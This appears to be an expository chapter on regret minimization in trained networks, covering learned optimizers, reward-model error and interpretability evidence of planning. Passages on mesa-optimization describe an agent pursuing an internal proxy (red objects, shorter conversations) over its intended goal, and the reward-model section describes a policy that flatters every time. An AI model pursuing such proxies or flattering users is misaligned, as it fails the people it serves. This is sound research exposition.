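A broad enough training distribution can still lead to a worst-case guarantee. Mohri, Sanford and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization*, study a decision-maker who acts on a predictor's forecast of an opponent's next move. They prove that if the decision-maker always picks the best action for the forecast, some game and some sequence of moves make regret grow linearly with the number of rounds $T$, however good the predictor is. But if the predictor uses the coin formula above and the decision-maker picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\sqrt{T}\,U}$, where $U$ is the action's expected payoff under the forecast, the resulting rule behaves much like Hedge. For a fixed number of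 actions, its regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$ on every sequence.

Training on a narrower distribution gives no such protection. Mohri and colleagues trained a small transformer on 1,024-bit sequences in which each bit had a one-third chance of being 1 in the first half and a two-thirds chance in the second. On new sequences of the same kind, its regret was about −0.16 per bit, so it did better than any fixed guess. The best predictor for this pattern guesses 0 throughout the first half and 1 throughout the second. If the halves were reversed, that predictor would be right about a third of the time, while a fixed guess would be right about half the time, so its regret would grow by about 1/6 per bit.

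### Training on regret itself

Park and colleagues proposed regret-loss, a training loss meant to reduce a network's worst-case regret. Ideally the loss would be the network's largest regret over all bounded sequences, but finding the worst sequence is usually too hard. They instead draw several random sequences and average the network's regrets, giving larger regrets more weight. For example, if three sequences have regrets of 1, 2 and 4, and each weight is proportional to the regret raised to the power $k$, the average is 3 for $k=1$ and about 3.9 for $k=4$. As $k$ and the number of sequences grow, the loss approaches a function of the worst-case regret. Computing the loss doesn't require labels for the right actions.

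Their most precise theorem concerns a much simpler case, in which a network with a single layer of linear attention is trained to minimize squared regret on one random sequence at a time. Such a layer weights each past loss vector by a score and adds up the results. If the loss vectors are independent and symmetric about zero, every global optimum of training computes the same function, which gives all past losses equal scores and moves opposite to their sum. When the components of the losses are uncorrelated and a final step moves the output to the nearest allowed choice, this function is follow-the-regularized-leader with a squared penalty. That rule is no-regret on every bounded sequence, including sequences unlike the training data.

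Training on patternless noise can produce such a rule because the training loss squares the regret. Future losses are independent of past ones and average zero, so every policy has the same expected regret, and training on plain regret would teach the network nothing. Squared regret, however, is smaller when the network's total loss rises and falls with that of the best fixed choice. Moving against past losses has this effect because it brings the network closer to whichever choice will turn out best in hindsight.

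That theorem covers choices inside a ball, whereas most decision problems need probabilities over actions. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, extend the analysis to probabilities. They show that training has a stationary point at which the network computes

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto e^{-k\sum_{i\le t}\ell_i(a)}.$$

The paper calls this rule smoothed fictitious play. It is Hedge with a step size $k$ of about $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $T$ is the number of rounds in each training sequence. A stationary point need not be an optimum, and the paper does not prove that training reaches it. But in its experiments, three networks trained from random starting weights on 20-round sequences with three actions came close to Hedge. Matching Hedge exactly would have required moving 2.7% of the probability on average.

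The step size could be a problem in deployment. The trained networks matched Hedge with a step size of about 0.45, which suits short sequences, and it can't change once the weights are frozen. If a loss of 1 alternates between two actions, Hedge with this step size loses about 1,100 more than the best fixed action over 20,000 rounds, and this regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With a step size tuned to 20,000 rounds, its regret would be at most about 83. A network that learned a no-regret rule for one length of deployment may therefore have linear regret over a much longer one.

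Park and Ozdaglar also introduce a loss based on swap regret, which compares the learner with alternatives that choose a replacement for each action separately. Suppose a learner plays A in 50 rounds where A and C lose 1 and B loses 0, then plays C in 50 rounds where A and B lose 1 and C loses 0. Its total loss is 50, the same as if it had always played B or always played C, so its ordinary regret is zero. But playing B whenever it had played A would have reduced its loss to zero, so its swap regret is 50.

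Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour's 2007 method keeps swap regret low by running one ordinary no-regret rule for each action. Each rule gives probabilities for what to play in place of its action. The learner then finds action probabilities that all these replacements together leave unchanged. Park and Ozdaglar build a network with one attention head, or parallel attention unit, for each rule, and a final layer that finds those probabilities. They prove that swap-regret training has a stationary point at which the network implements the method.

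Low swap regret matters most when several learners play one another. If all the players have no ordinary regret, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by committing to one fixed action. If they have no swap regret, it approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody gains by replacing one action with another every time they would play it. In a weighted version of rock-paper-scissors, the most a player could gain by such a replacement after 20 rounds was 0.063 for the trained networks, 0.062 for the original method and 0.111 for uniform play. Park and Ozdaglar got the 0.063 by multiplying the learned step size by the number of actions. Without that correction, it was 0.097.

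### A learned guess inside a proven rule

A guarantee is easier to secure if the network controls only part of the decision. *Learning not to Regret* (Sychrovský, Šustr and colleagues, 2023) starts from regret matching, the rule that CFR uses to turn total regrets into action probabilities. The predictive version adds a guess about the next round's regrets to the totals before the probabilities are computed. If two actions have total regrets of 2 and 1, and the guesses are −1 and +1, the adjusted totals are 1 and 2, so the chance of playing the first action falls from two thirds to one third.

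Sychrovský and colleagues meta-train a recurrent network to supply the guesses. Good guesses lower regret, and perfect ones would eliminate it. Bad guesses do limited damage because their size is capped and the totals include only regrets that actually occurred. If an action keeps doing badly, its real total eventually outweighs any guess in its favour. Regret therefore stays at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ on every bounded sequence, whatever the network's weights.

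This method was compared with a network that outputs the strategy directly, which has no such guarantee. The main test was the last betting round of no-limit Texas Hold'em, with about 62,000 states. The table shows the average number of steps each method needed to reach two levels of exploitability, which measures how far a strategy is from equilibrium.

| Method | Steps to reach 0.1 | Steps to reach 0.02 |
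|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | 128 | 615 |
| Predictive regret matching, standard guesses | 158 | 793 |
| Network chooses the strategy | 18 | 157 |
| Network supplies the guesses | 16 | 118 |

Both networks were much faster than the standard rules on games like those in training. The guarantee mattered when Sychrovský and colleagues trained the networks on variations of rock-paper-scissors and tested them on random games of the same size. The network that chose strategies directly got much worse, while the method with learned guesses kept improving and still beat the standard rules. But the guarantee does not ensure that the method stays fast on unfamiliar problems. In the poker game, its performance changed sharply when the researchers altered the accuracy of the solver that supplied the rewards.

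Mohri and colleagues protect an existing predictor in a similar way. Their procedure follows the predictor until its regret exceeds that of the Hedge-like rule by a set margin, then switches permanently to that rule. This rarely happens on data like those in training. For two actions and 1,000 rounds, one setting changes the probability of any event by at most 0.002. However, the margin is wide in short deployments. At that setting, it is still about 0.35 per round after 1,000 rounds, while for a run of a million rounds it falls to about 0.016 by the end.

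They also show that a transformer can carry out this procedure approximately with four extra layers. They trained the small transformer from the bit-prediction experiment this way by adding sequences on which the original had high regret. The new network kept the regret of −0.16 on the original pattern, and its regret per round also approached zero on seven other patterns. All eight test patterns were random, so the experiment did not include an adversary who responds to the network's choices.

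### Pre-training on human decisions

Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of mostly human writing, a stage called pre-training. They do not usually train the models on regret, but Park and colleagues suggest that pre-training could produce no-regret behaviour if the text records human decisions in a suitable way. Their example is a record of the films someone clicked on each day, followed by a survey answer naming the person's favourite. The clicks are a noisy sign of a preference that the text never states, and the answer reflects the preference itself.

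The hypothesis makes these assumptions:

- Each decision problem has a hidden loss for every action, and it does not change.
- The text reports several noisy observations of those losses.
- The text then names the action that is best for the hidden losses.
- In the basic theorem, the hidden losses and the noise follow normal distributions.
- The model is flexible enough to learn the resulting probabilities, and training finds the best weights.

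A model that predicts this text perfectly names each action with the probability that it is best, given the observations. Suppose the hidden losses have mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, all independent. Applying Bayes' rule and multiplying through by a constant, the model's choice after $t$ observations has the same distribution as

$$\arg\min_a\left[\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ell_i(a)+\sigma\sqrt{t+\sigma^2/\tau^2}\;\xi_a\right],$$

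where each $\xi_a$ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. This is follow-the-perturbed-leader, a no-regret rule that adds random noise to each action's total loss and picks the lowest result. With $\sigma=\tau=1$, if one action's total is 10 lower than the other's after 100 rounds, the model picks it about 76% of the time. The noise grows like $\sqrt{t}$, which is enough to keep an adversary from predicting the choices but small compared with a lead that grows in proportion to $t$.

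The model's uncertainty about the hidden preference therefore produces useful randomness in its actions if the deployer samples from its probabilities. If the deployer always takes the most likely action, this randomness disappears and the rule becomes follow-the-leader. The same weights can thus be no-regret under one sampling setting and have linear regret under another.

The assumptions are hard to meet because people often write down poor decisions, their preferences change, and many texts report a choice without the evidence behind it. Park and colleagues relax some of the conditions, including the requirement that the hidden losses are normally distributed, but acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold for existing models, whose training data are mostly secret. Their hypothesis explains how pre-training could lead to no-regret behaviour, but whether it does has to be tested on released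 models.

### The cost of clearing memory

All these networks depend on their record of past losses, but many deployed systems start each conversation with an empty memory. Suppose a system chooses between two actions in 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each, and the same action is best throughout. The Hedge bound of $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln K}$ is about 5.9 for one conversation, which adds up to about 59,000 over all of them. A single Hedge learner that kept its memory for all million rounds would have a bound of about 590. In general, dividing a deployment into $N$ equal conversations multiplies the total bound by $\sqrt{N}$.

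Both figures are upper bounds, but actual losses can follow the same pattern. In the last two rows of the table, one action always loses 1 and the other always loses 0, and the step size is tuned to the time between resets.

| | Memory cleared after each conversation | Memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| Regret bound, equal starting weights | 58,900 | 589 |
| Actual expected regret, equal starting weights | 32,000 | 295 |
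| Actual expected regret, 99-to-1 preference for the wrong action | 200,000 | 1,960 |

The last row shows why the contents of the weights matter. Clearing the memory returns a network to the preferences it acquired in training. This does little harm if those preferences are right, but if they are wrong, every new user has to correct the same mistake, and the correction disappears when the conversation ends.

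A limited context, the amount of earlier text a model can process, has a similar effect even within one endless conversation. Mohri and colleagues recount a result by Jon Schneider and Kiran Vodrahalli that a learner restricted to the last $L$ rounds cannot guarantee average regret below order $1/\sqrt{L}$, however long it runs. Restarting Hedge every $L$ rounds achieves that rate. Limited memory also makes it harder to add a guarantee to an existing model. Mohri and colleagues construct a predictor whose context covers half of the sequence, and any replacement with the same context either differs substantially from the original or has regret of more than 1/24 per round on some sequence. A longer context makes it possible to add the guarantee while staying close to the original.

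Sharing one memory across all conversations can do worse than starting fresh in each. If the best action alternates from one conversation to the next, a single Hedge learner tuned for a million rounds adapts too slowly and has a total loss of about 500,000. A learner that restarts with each conversation keeps its total loss within 59,000 of the loss from playing the best action in every conversation. A shared memory would also let one user's false reports influence the answers others receive, and could carry private information between users. A separate memory for each user avoids both problems and still preserves that user's corrections for later conversations.

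## Learned optimizers and the objective they serve

Training with one learning rule can produce a network that carries out another while its weights stay frozen. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced terms for a similar case, in which training produces a network that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. The training algorithm, which searches through settings of the weights, is the base optimizer, and its criterion is the base objective. If the trained network also searches, it is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, and its criterion is the mesa-objective.

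Whether a system is an optimizer depends on how it computes its output, not on how good the output is. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because only the person who designed it searched for a way to do that.

Programmers choose the base objective but have only indirect control over the mesa-objective. For example, an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red may learn to search for routes to red things. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, it will plan an efficient route to a red object instead of a door.

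### When training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training is more likely to produce search when the situations a network faces vary widely. A few simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, whereas chess has far too many positions for that. They illustrate the argument with a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training supplies $P$ bits, and the environment has $N$ situations that each need a different policy. Building in the ability to do $x$ bits of search costs $f(x)$ of the training bits, and training spreads the rest over all the situations. Each situation then receives

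$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

bits. The second term isn't divided by $N$, because the network can devote its whole search to the situation it is in.

If $P=10{,}000$ and $f(x)=x^2$, the total is highest at $x=N/2$. With 10 situations, the best network does 5 bits of search and has 997.5 bits of tuning for each situation. With 100 situations, it does 50 bits of search and has only 75 bits of tuning.

The model assumes that training finds the best division, but gradient descent may not find it. A partly built search procedure may not lower the loss at all, so a series of small improvements might never produce a complete one. Hubinger and colleagues also expect learned search to be more likely if training favours short programs or the network can store intermediate results. Penalizing computing time makes learned search less likely, and so does building in a search algorithm, as KataGo's programmers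 did.

### Searching and minimizing regret

A learned optimizer need not minimize regret, and a regret minimizer need not search.

| | Does not search | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not learn from losses** | A lookup policy, which stores one action for each situation | A frozen chess program that examines possible continuations |
| **Learns from losses** | Hedge | A model-based learner, which updates a model of its environment and searches it for plans |

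The chess program may examine a million continuations before each move, but like KataGo, it can keep losing in the same way. Hedge would eventually abandon a losing action, even though it tracks only each action's total loss and doesn't predict what the action leads to.

Hedge is a borderline case. Its probabilities minimize the expected past loss plus a penalty for uneven probabilities, so in one sense it optimizes. But it computes them directly from a formula without searching through candidates, so it is on the left of the table. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that no general and precise definition of an optimizer exists.

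A delivery robot that records which streets are blocked and then plans a new route is a model-based learner, but not necessarily a no-regret one. If it always takes the route its model ranks first, an adversary who knows the model can block that route every day, just as an adversary can defeat follow-the-leader.

### Which loss the regret concerns

If a frozen network contains a no-regret rule, the guarantee covers only the loss that the rule uses. This could be the training loss, a reward the network receives during use, or an internal proxy, which is a quantity the network computes that correlated with low loss during training.

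Suppose a support chatbot can either ask detailed questions (script A) or offer a quick standard fix (script B). The developer trained the chatbot to solve problems, users now rate it, and it internally tracks how long conversations last. The table shows the expected losses over 1,000 conversations.

| Loss | Always A | Always B | Regret of always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem unsolved (training loss) | 100 | 600 | 500 |
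| Bad rating (observed reward) | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Long conversation (internal proxy) | 800 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose the chatbot runs Hedge on the length of conversations and can tell how long each would have been under either script. The Hedge bound limits its regret on length to about 19, so it uses script A fewer than 27 times in expectation, and its regret on unsolved problems is at least 486. With a better learning rule, the chatbot would settle on the wrong script sooner.

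All three losses may have favoured the same script in training, for example if only conversations that were going badly ran long. The training loss would then not favour a network that tracks unsolved problems over one that tracks conversation length.

### Reward-model error and regret

The objective can also go wrong before the policy's training starts. Developers often can't write down the reward they want, so they train a reward model to predict it from data, such as people's judgments of answers. They then train the policy to score well on those predictions. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error in the reward model guarantees that the policy has low regret. Regret here is the true reward the policy loses compared with the best policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data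 distributions on which the error is that low and the regret is still high.

A single choice among answers shows how both can be true. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's average error on the test data, and let $q$ be the share of the rarest answer in those data. Suppose answer $a$ is truly the best, but the policy picks $b$ because its predicted reward is highest. The true reward lost is at most the model's error on $a$ plus its error on $b$. Each answer makes up at least a share $q$ of the data, so these two errors together contribute at least $q$ times their sum to the average. This gives

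$$\text{regret}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{q}.$$

Suppose ordinary answers have a reward of 0.5, which the model predicts correctly, and flattering answers have a reward of 0, but the model predicts 1. Flattering answers make up 0.1% of the data, so the average error is only 0.001. A policy that maximizes predicted reward flatters every time and loses 0.5 per answer. The bound is $0.001/0.001=1$, so it doesn't rule out that loss. An average error of 0.00001 on the same data would limit the regret to 0.01, but if flattering answers were a hundred times rarer, the same error would again allow high regret.

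Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems persist. With the most common penalty, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose flattering answers start at 0.1% and their predicted reward is 0.5 higher than that of other answers. Their share rises to about 1.2% with $\beta=0.2$, but to 96% with $\beta=0.05$. The stronger penalty also limits how much the policy can improve where the reward model is right.

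### The dispute over reward

Even with a perfect reward model, the trained policy might not pursue reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, TurnTrout argues that it usually will not. The essay defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

The argument starts from what reward does during training. REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy gradient methods, updates the weights by

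$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha R\,\nabla\log\pi_w(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size, $R$ is the reward that followed action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi_w$ is the policy. The reward only scales the step. It need not be an input to the network, and nothing in the formula requires the network to represent it.

TurnTrout gives the example of a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press causes an update that strengthens whatever computations led to that result, such as recognizing trash and moving towards it. If the robot later works out that the button causes the updates, it has no evident reason to press the button itself, because training never strengthened a computation aimed at the button.

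One objection is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge to a policy that maximizes reward. TurnTrout answers that the proofs assume far more exploration than any real system can do, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

In September 2023 TurnTrout added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. Model-free methods adjust a policy using its rewards, without a built-in model that predicts the results of actions. The note excludes programs such as AlphaZero, which search for the moves with the best predicted results.

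Critics reply that the argument fails even with this restriction, because a model-free method can produce a network that computes something quite different from what the method computes. Their example is the recurrent network that switches slot machines when the payoffs swap. REINFORCE has no model of the machines, but it can train this network to use the rewards it observes to collect more reward.

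This example shows that we can't infer what a trained policy pursues just from knowing that a model-free algorithm trained it. It does not show that policies usually pursue reward, though TurnTrout acknowledges that some will. The example also doesn't meet the essay's definition of a reward optimizer, because getting points from the machines is both the task and the reward. A better test would add a third lever that sets the network's reward input to 1 without awarding any points. A network that kept pulling this lever would meet the definition.

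The recurrent network may not need the reward as an input. Suppose a light came on with every payout in training, and the network received the light as input instead of the reward. It would learn to play whichever machine turned the light on. If someone later connected the light to the worse machine, the network could have low regret measured by the light but high regret measured by points. An inner learner's objective therefore depends on which signals it receives and how they correlated with reward across the training tasks.

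### Gradient descent inside transformers

The best-known evidence for a learning rule inside a trained network comes from small regression problems. Each prompt contains examples $(x_i,y_i)$ of a new linear function, followed by an input $x_q$ whose output the transformer must predict. Johannes von Oswald and co-authors showed that a single self-attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent on the squared error, as *When Context Sticks* (2026) recounts. They also found that ordinary training can produce the weights they had constructed by hand.

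The construction is short. Suppose the prediction is $Wx$, with $W$ starting at zero. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on half the total squared error gives $W=\eta\sum_i y_ix_i^\top$, so the prediction is

$$\hat y=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

A layer of linear attention computes the same sum if its score for each example is $x_i\cdot x_q$. With the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, a query of 3 and $\eta=0.2$, the prediction is $0.2\,(6+24)=6$, which is correct for $y=2x$.

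*Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes results showing that transformers trained on regression approximate gradient descent and can learn corrections for the curvature of the loss. They can also emulate ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. One theorem shows that the best possible weights implement a single gradient step with a separate scale for each direction, and that each layer in a stack can perform one step.

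These transformers learn from their prompts with frozen weights, but the one-step rule isn't always no-regret. It computes every gradient at $W=0$, whereas online gradient descent uses the current weights. Suppose every example is $(1,1)$ and training on prompts with 20 examples has led to $\eta=1/20$. The prediction for a query of 1 is correct after 20 examples, but it is 2 after 40 and 5 after 100. The best fixed $W$ has no error, so the layer's regret grows faster than the number of rounds. Dividing the summed gradients by the number of examples would prevent this.

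It is less clear that language models work this way. *When Context Sticks* describes an argument that GPT-style models do, so that learning from examples in a prompt amounts to implicit fine-tuning. The regression experiments support this only weakly, because their examples come in neat pairs that all share a single known loss, which is rarely true of ordinary text.

Two systems can also produce similar outputs using different algorithms. *When Context Sticks* presents a rival account in which the model performs implicit Bayesian inference about what produced the examples. The two accounts can be hard to tell apart, because ridge regression with the right penalty gives exactly the Bayesian prediction when the weights and the noise follow normal distributions. If the gradient account is correct, the inner loss is prediction error on examples in the prompt, which may have little to do with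 how much an answer harms a user.

A designer can also build the inner optimizer into the architecture. Each main layer of *MesaNet* (2025) solves a fitting problem on the sequence so far, and training determines only what the layer fits.

### Plans in Sokoban and chess networks

Researchers have found clearer evidence of search in networks that play games. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network trained to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in search. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the network's internal state which way the next box would leave each square. Across the board, these predictions formed connected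 routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and changed the network's internal state to represent the long one. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in about a third of levels at most. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, as one would expect if the network were searching.

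In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues could predict a similar network's actions about 50 steps ahead from its internal state. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the algorithm. The network stores routes in 59 of its channels, which are grids of numbers that match the board. Erasing the stored values in those channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels that do not store routes.

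The weights between channels extend each route one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. An obstacle adds negative values that travel back along a blocked route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. Using this knowledge, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which let the agent solve a level on a 40-by-40 board although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

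This is strong evidence of search, because the researchers could find the plan, change it and trace how the network builds it. However, the plan improves while the agent stands still and receives no new losses, so the experiments do not show that the network learns from its failures.

The evidence from chess is less complete. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and co-authors studied the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, without the program's separate tree search. They replaced the network's internal activity on one square at a time with activity from a slightly different position. The odds of the correct move fell unusually far when the replaced square was one that a piece would reach only later in the winning line. This suggests that the network looks ahead along one line of play, but Jenner and co-authors did not test whether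 it compares several lines.

A network can also find the right move but not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) computed which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher for the correct move. The last layers tended to favour safer moves over sacrifices. Steering the network away from this tendency led it to solve 71.7% of the puzzles.

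A no-regret rule inside a network could fail in the same way if later layers override the action it selects. Finding such a rule would therefore not be enough to show that the network's actions have low regret.

### Rhymes planned in advance

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two ways a model could complete a rhyming couplet. It could improvise, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could plan, choosing the rhyme early and writing the line to fit. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and co-authors found evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model had internal features for "rabbit" active before it wrote the second line, and suppressing them changed the line's ending.

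Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning strictly in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to produce that word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The largest model represented "accountant" internally before writing it, which helped the model choose "an" over "a". When the researchers turned off the features representing "accountant", the model chose "an" less reliably.

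The models planned less when they wrote couplets. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, and the larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. This effect is substantial because the largest model correctly rhymed only about 60% of ordinary couplets. But the words before the new rhyme did not lead into it any better than the original words did, so the models showed forward planning with little backward planning.

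Results differ in other models. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a linear probe could predict the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. Replacing that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme produced the other rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in any other model tested. Those models kept using the last word of the first line to choose the rhyme. The probes alone would have wrongly suggested that they used the information at the line break.

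Simpler planning may be more common. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that all 23 models it tested chose between "a" and "an" to fit a later answer. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pre-training puts little pressure on models to plan further ahead. Pre-training always supplies the correct earlier words from human text, so a model that would have wrongly chosen "a" never has to continue from that mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own text might create more pressure to plan, because an early mistake then affects everything that follows.

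A model can choose a rhyme early without comparing several candidates, so these experiments are weaker evidence of search than the Sokoban results. They are also not evidence of regret minimization, because the models received no losses between the first line and the rhyme.

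## Measured regret of language models

The most direct test of the second claim is to give a model with fixed weights a repeated decision problem, put the past losses in its prompt, and measure its regret. No-regret is a claim about every allowed sequence of losses and arbitrarily long runs, but an experiment covers only a few sequences and usually a few hundred rounds at most. Regret that keeps growing at a steady rate on even one sequence is strong evidence against the claim, while low regret shows only that the model performs well on the sequences tested.

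### Two tests for sublinear regret

In their 2024 study of language models, Park and colleagues proposed two statistical tests. The trend test looks at the average regret $R_t/t$ after each round and counts how often it falls from one round to the next. If each step were an independent coin flip between a fall and a rise, the chance of at least $s$ falls in $T-1$ steps would be

$$\frac{1}{2^{T-1}}\sum_{k=s}^{T-1}\binom{T-1}{k}.$$

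For example, at least 60 falls in 99 steps would happen by luck about 2% of the time. The regression test fits the line

$$\log R_t=\beta\log t+\alpha,$$

which treats regret as proportional to $t^\beta$. A slope $\beta$ below 1 suggests that regret is sublinear.

A policy with linear regret can pass both tests. Suppose a policy loses 10 more than the best action in rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on, and matches it in all other rounds. Its regret is 100 after 100 rounds and 1,000 after 1,000. Over the first 100 rounds, its average regret falls in 90 of the 99 steps, so the trend test gives a p-value of about $3\times10^{-18}$, and the fitted slope is about 0.72. The tests are more convincing when a study also runs rules with proven guarantees on the same losses, as this one did.

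### Full feedback

Park and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B. Each prompt listed the losses of both actions in every past round and asked the model to assign a probability to each action. It did not mention regret or explain how to use the history. The losses ranged from 0 to 10. In some runs they were random, and in others they followed a straight line or a sine wave.

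Regret was sublinear by these tests in most cases, though GPT-3.5 and the open models did worse than GPT-4. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than two no-regret rules, follow-the-perturbed-leader and a version of follow-the-regularized-leader equivalent to Hedge. When the models explained their choices, they tended to mention sums or averages of past losses and to favour some randomness, both of which no-regret rules use.

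The longest runs lasted 500 rounds. To keep the prompts short, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the total past loss of each action. The table shows the fitted slopes.

| Losses | GPT-4o | Regularized leader | Perturbed leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, normal | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Linear trend | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Sine wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

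GPT-4o's slopes are all below 1, but a slope of 0.85 means very slow improvement. If that slope persisted, halving the average regret would take about 100 times as many rounds, compared with about 6 times as many for a slope of 0.6. On the sine wave, GPT-4o's p-value in the trend test was 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Random losses are also an easy test. With full feedback, the action that is better on average soon has the smaller total loss, so even follow-the-leader does well. Sequences that defeat follow-the-leader are more informative, and Park and colleagues tried two standard ones. In the first, the better action alternated. GPT-4 predicted the next loss from the pattern and had low regret. In the second, the losses alternated for a while, and then the same action lost in every remaining round. GPT-4 had negative regret when it was given the full history, meaning it beat every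 fixed action. When it was given only the totals, its regret was much larger than that of the two no-regret rules.

This difference suggests that GPT-4 was not running Hedge. Hedge's probabilities depend only on the totals, so replacing the full history with the totals would not change them. GPT-4 did well by using the order of the losses, which the totals leave out.

### Charging the favoured action

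Park and colleagues then designed two sequences to be harder to predict. In the first, the better action still alternated, but the losses no longer repeated exactly. In round $t$, the better action's loss was $25/t$ (at most 10), and the other action's loss was a random number between 9 and 10. In 20 runs each with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither statistical test rejected linear regret. A model that kept predicting the alternation would have lost almost nothing in later rounds, so a little noise seems to have disrupted GPT-4's use of the pattern.

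The second sequence reacts to the model:

1. The model gives a probability for each of the two actions.
2. The experimenter assigns a loss of 10 to the action with the higher probability and 0 to the other.
3. The model sees both losses and chooses again.

The two actions' losses add up to 10 in every round, so the better fixed action loses at most 5 per round on average. A model that gives one of the actions a probability of 0.7 in every round loses 7 per round in expectation, so its regret is at least 200 after 100 rounds. The Hedge bound for losses of this size is about 59. A model that always gives both actions equal probability also has linear regret if the experimenter always breaks ties the same way.

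To have low regret on this sequence, a model must keep its action probabilities nearly equal most of the time but shift them away from whichever action has lost more. Neither test could reject linear regret for GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. This does not prove that their regret is linear, but this sequence matches the definition of no-regret more closely than the others do, because its losses depend on the model's own choices.

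### Bandit feedback

With bandit feedback, a model sees only the result of the action it took, so it also has to explore. Suppose one slot machine gives a point with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. A greedy player tries each once and then always plays the one with the higher average. With probability $0.4\times0.4=0.16$, the better machine gives nothing on its only trial and the worse one gives a point. The better machine's average then stays at zero while the other's stays above zero, so the player never tries the better machine again and earns 0.2 fewer points per round in expectation than it would by playing that machine.

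Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, looked for this failure in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In their main test, the model chose among five buttons, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. They varied five features of the prompt, including whether it hinted at exploring and whether it listed every past round or only each button's average reward.

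Most runs lasted 100 rounds, with only 10 or 20 runs per setting, because every round requires a separate model query. So few runs can't be used to compare rewards reliably, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues also counted the runs in which a model never pressed the best button in the second half. They compared the models with the greedy rule and two standard bandit algorithms. The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) adds a bonus to the average payoff of options it has tried less often. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payoff for each option from its current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. In the table, a reward of 0 means always pressing a worse button and 1 means always pressing the best one.

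| Method | Runs without the best button in the last half | Median reward |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.47 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.55 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0% | 0.47 |

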